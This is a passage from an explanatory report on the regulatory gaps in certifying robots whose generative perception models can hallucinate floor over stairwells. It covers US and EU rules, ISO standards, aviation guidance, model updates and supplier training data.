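In the United States, no general federal scheme requires independent approval of a robot's perception software before sale. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. Much depends on voluntary standards, including the American version of ISO 10218, and on buyers' contracts and the threat of lawsuits. A company could sell the four-legged robot there without an independent assessment of the completion model. The company could be held liable, but a court would normally consider this only after somebody had been hurt.

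Aviation requires approval before use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024. A developer has to define the operational design domain, show that the data represent it, verify the trained model and plan for monitoring in service. The guidance concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service, so it clearly covers frozen models.

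It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them and leaves more autonomous systems for later, so it is not a complete answer for robots. Aviation still shows that a regulator can ask for evidence about data and training without first deciding whether a model is "self-evolving". The July 2026 amendment brings the two fields slightly closer, because the European Union also corrected its aviation law so that future aviation rules take full account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

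### No SOTIF standard for most robots

Functional safety standards address faults, but hallucinations usually occur without one. For carmakers, ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and the draft ISO 6135 would provide similar coverage for earth-moving machinery. There appears to be no published equivalent for walking, service and warehouse robots. Their makers can apply the method in ISO 21448, but assessors have no agreed list of what a robot's SOTIF analysis should contain.

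The general machinery standard, ISO 12100, is being revised. IBF Solutions reports that the draft includes material from a 2021 technical report on machine learning and addresses unintended self-developing behaviour in the risk assessment. This would help with robots that learn unsafe behaviour in service, but would help less with SceneSense, whose limitation is present from the start and does not change.

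### No required marking of completed data

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of record that could help an investigator. One lists the versions of safety software that have been uploaded, and must remain available for five years after each upload. The other covers safety-related decisions in self-evolving systems, and must be kept for one year. Neither rule expressly requires the robot to record whether a sensor measured a patch of floor or a model predicted it. A log could include the planner's decision to accept a patch with an 88% probability of floor but omit the fact that the lidar had never reached it.

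The EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Lawmakers wanted to protect people from deception. A voxel map inside a robot is not obviously any of these kinds of content, so the requirement may not cover a floor that a model generates in that map.

The Commission could close this gap when it writes the AI requirements for machinery, because those requirements must reflect the Act's record-keeping rules. A requirement to store the origin of each value would be easy to meet in a new design but harder in a system like the one Achey and colleagues built, which merges measurements and predictions into a single probability.

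### No agreed measure of hallucination

A certifier testing a laser scanner knows which test object to use and what the scanner has to do. There is no comparable test for floor that a generative model has filled in. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination. Floor drawn over a stairwell is a hallucination according to Jin and colleagues but not according to Aithal and colleagues.

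The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but it sets no minimum accuracy for areas of floor that a model fills in. A manufacturer might choose average depth error, but a model that misses a hole can score better on that metric than one that shows it. The Commission has asked for standards on accuracy and robustness. In September 2025, Gorenflos López expected most of the AI Act standards to be at least 12 months late. Even after a general standard is finished, hazards and thresholds would probably still have to be chosen for each kind of machine.

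### Reliability levels that count the wrong failures

Performance levels can mislead buyers. In the SceneSense example with two computers, a buyer who sees "PL d" could reasonably think that the system takes a dangerous step at most once in a million hours, but that figure would describe only the hardware.

TS 22440, now in preparation, is the most direct remedy because it is meant to supplement the existing standards. The car industry is working on the same problem. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions predicted that the next edition, expected in 2027, would adapt its software requirements to machine learning and include guidance on training data. Better development rules would make bugs and poor data less likely, but they would not produce an hourly rate for hidden stairwells.

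Certifiers also need people and tools suited to AI. Intertek observes that traditional safety teams may lack experience in validating models and analysing bias in data, and that tools for simulating and monitoring AI behaviour are still emerging. As of April 2025, the European notified bodies had a working group on AI-powered safety features, but the European Commission could not yet say whether a manufacturer would need separate notified bodies for the machine and its AI.

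### Components without a safety rating

Much of a robot's perception software has no performance level, because its developers don't regard it as part of a safety function. The equivalent for cars is the rating QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality processes are sufficient under ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injury, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone can control it. They rate the function QM if the combination is low enough.

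*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) shows how a functional safety analysis can leave a hazard unaddressed. The researchers, who work at Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable, but the functional safety analysis rated unintended activation QM (quality management) and required no safe state because the driver remains responsible for the car.

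A separate SOTIF analysis of the same event found that it could cause severe injury and that drivers could usually, but not always, control it. Under ISO 21448, that calls for further assessment of the residual risk. The team traced one possible cause to a flaw in what the network had learned, and proposed using different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

The study shows that a low rating for faults is no evidence of low risk from hallucinations. The team assumed that the risk in its example was above the acceptable limit, so the study doesn't show how often such cases matter.

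The problem is more serious for the four-legged robot, which has no driver. A warehouse robot can use unrated navigation software fairly safely because a rated scanner stops it before it hits anyone. If the four-legged robot has no rated sensor to detect missing floor, its unrated planner and completion model alone determine whether it steps into a stairwell. The AI Act's narrower definition could make it easier to leave such a model unrated.

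The Machinery Regulation partly closes this gap, because the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover every hazard the machine may generate, however the software is labelled. An analyst who works backwards from the dangerous step, as in STPA, will find the completion model, which they would miss if they started from a list of safety-rated components.

### Reassessment after an update

A manufacturer can send a retrained model to every robot it has sold in a single night. The Machinery Regulation has a concept for risky changes to machines already in use, the "substantial modification", but most model updates would probably fall outside it. The definition requires all of the following:

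- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A monthly update that the manufacturer announced in the manual fails the first condition, so it is not a substantial modification. This would be true even if the update increased the risk by making the model draw floor over a kind of stairwell that the previous version recognised.

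The manufacturer still has some responsibility. Robots it sells after the update must meet the safety requirements, and a company with a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about changes that could affect conformity. But there is no rule for how much of the testing to repeat when only the weights change. The future requirements on monitoring and incident reporting should help reveal bad updates, though mostly after the robots have received them.

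The European Commission says that certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire. A product that falls under new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements. The manufacturer might not have to reassess an unchanged brake or motor, but someone still has to judge whether the new model undermines the old safety argument.

### Training data that the robot maker cannot inspect

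A robot maker may build its completion model by adapting another company's foundation model with a few thousand maps of its own. The maker knows what is in those maps but may know very little about the data that gave the model most of its prior. If the supplier doesn't disclose that data, the maker can't check whether it included open shafts, or whether it included pictures of a test building.

Assessors increasingly expect makers to provide evidence about the training data, in line with the methods for safety cases, the aviation guidance and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A maker that can't inspect the data can only test the model from outside, for example on staged drops, and such tests can't show which kinds of drop the data lacked.

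The AI Act imposes transparency duties on providers of general-purpose models. Its article on responsibilities along the supply chain also requires many suppliers to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs. The Commission does not have to carry that article over into the Machinery Regulation. Unless it adds something similar, a robot maker could have a legal duty to vouch for its training data without a right to learn what the data contain.
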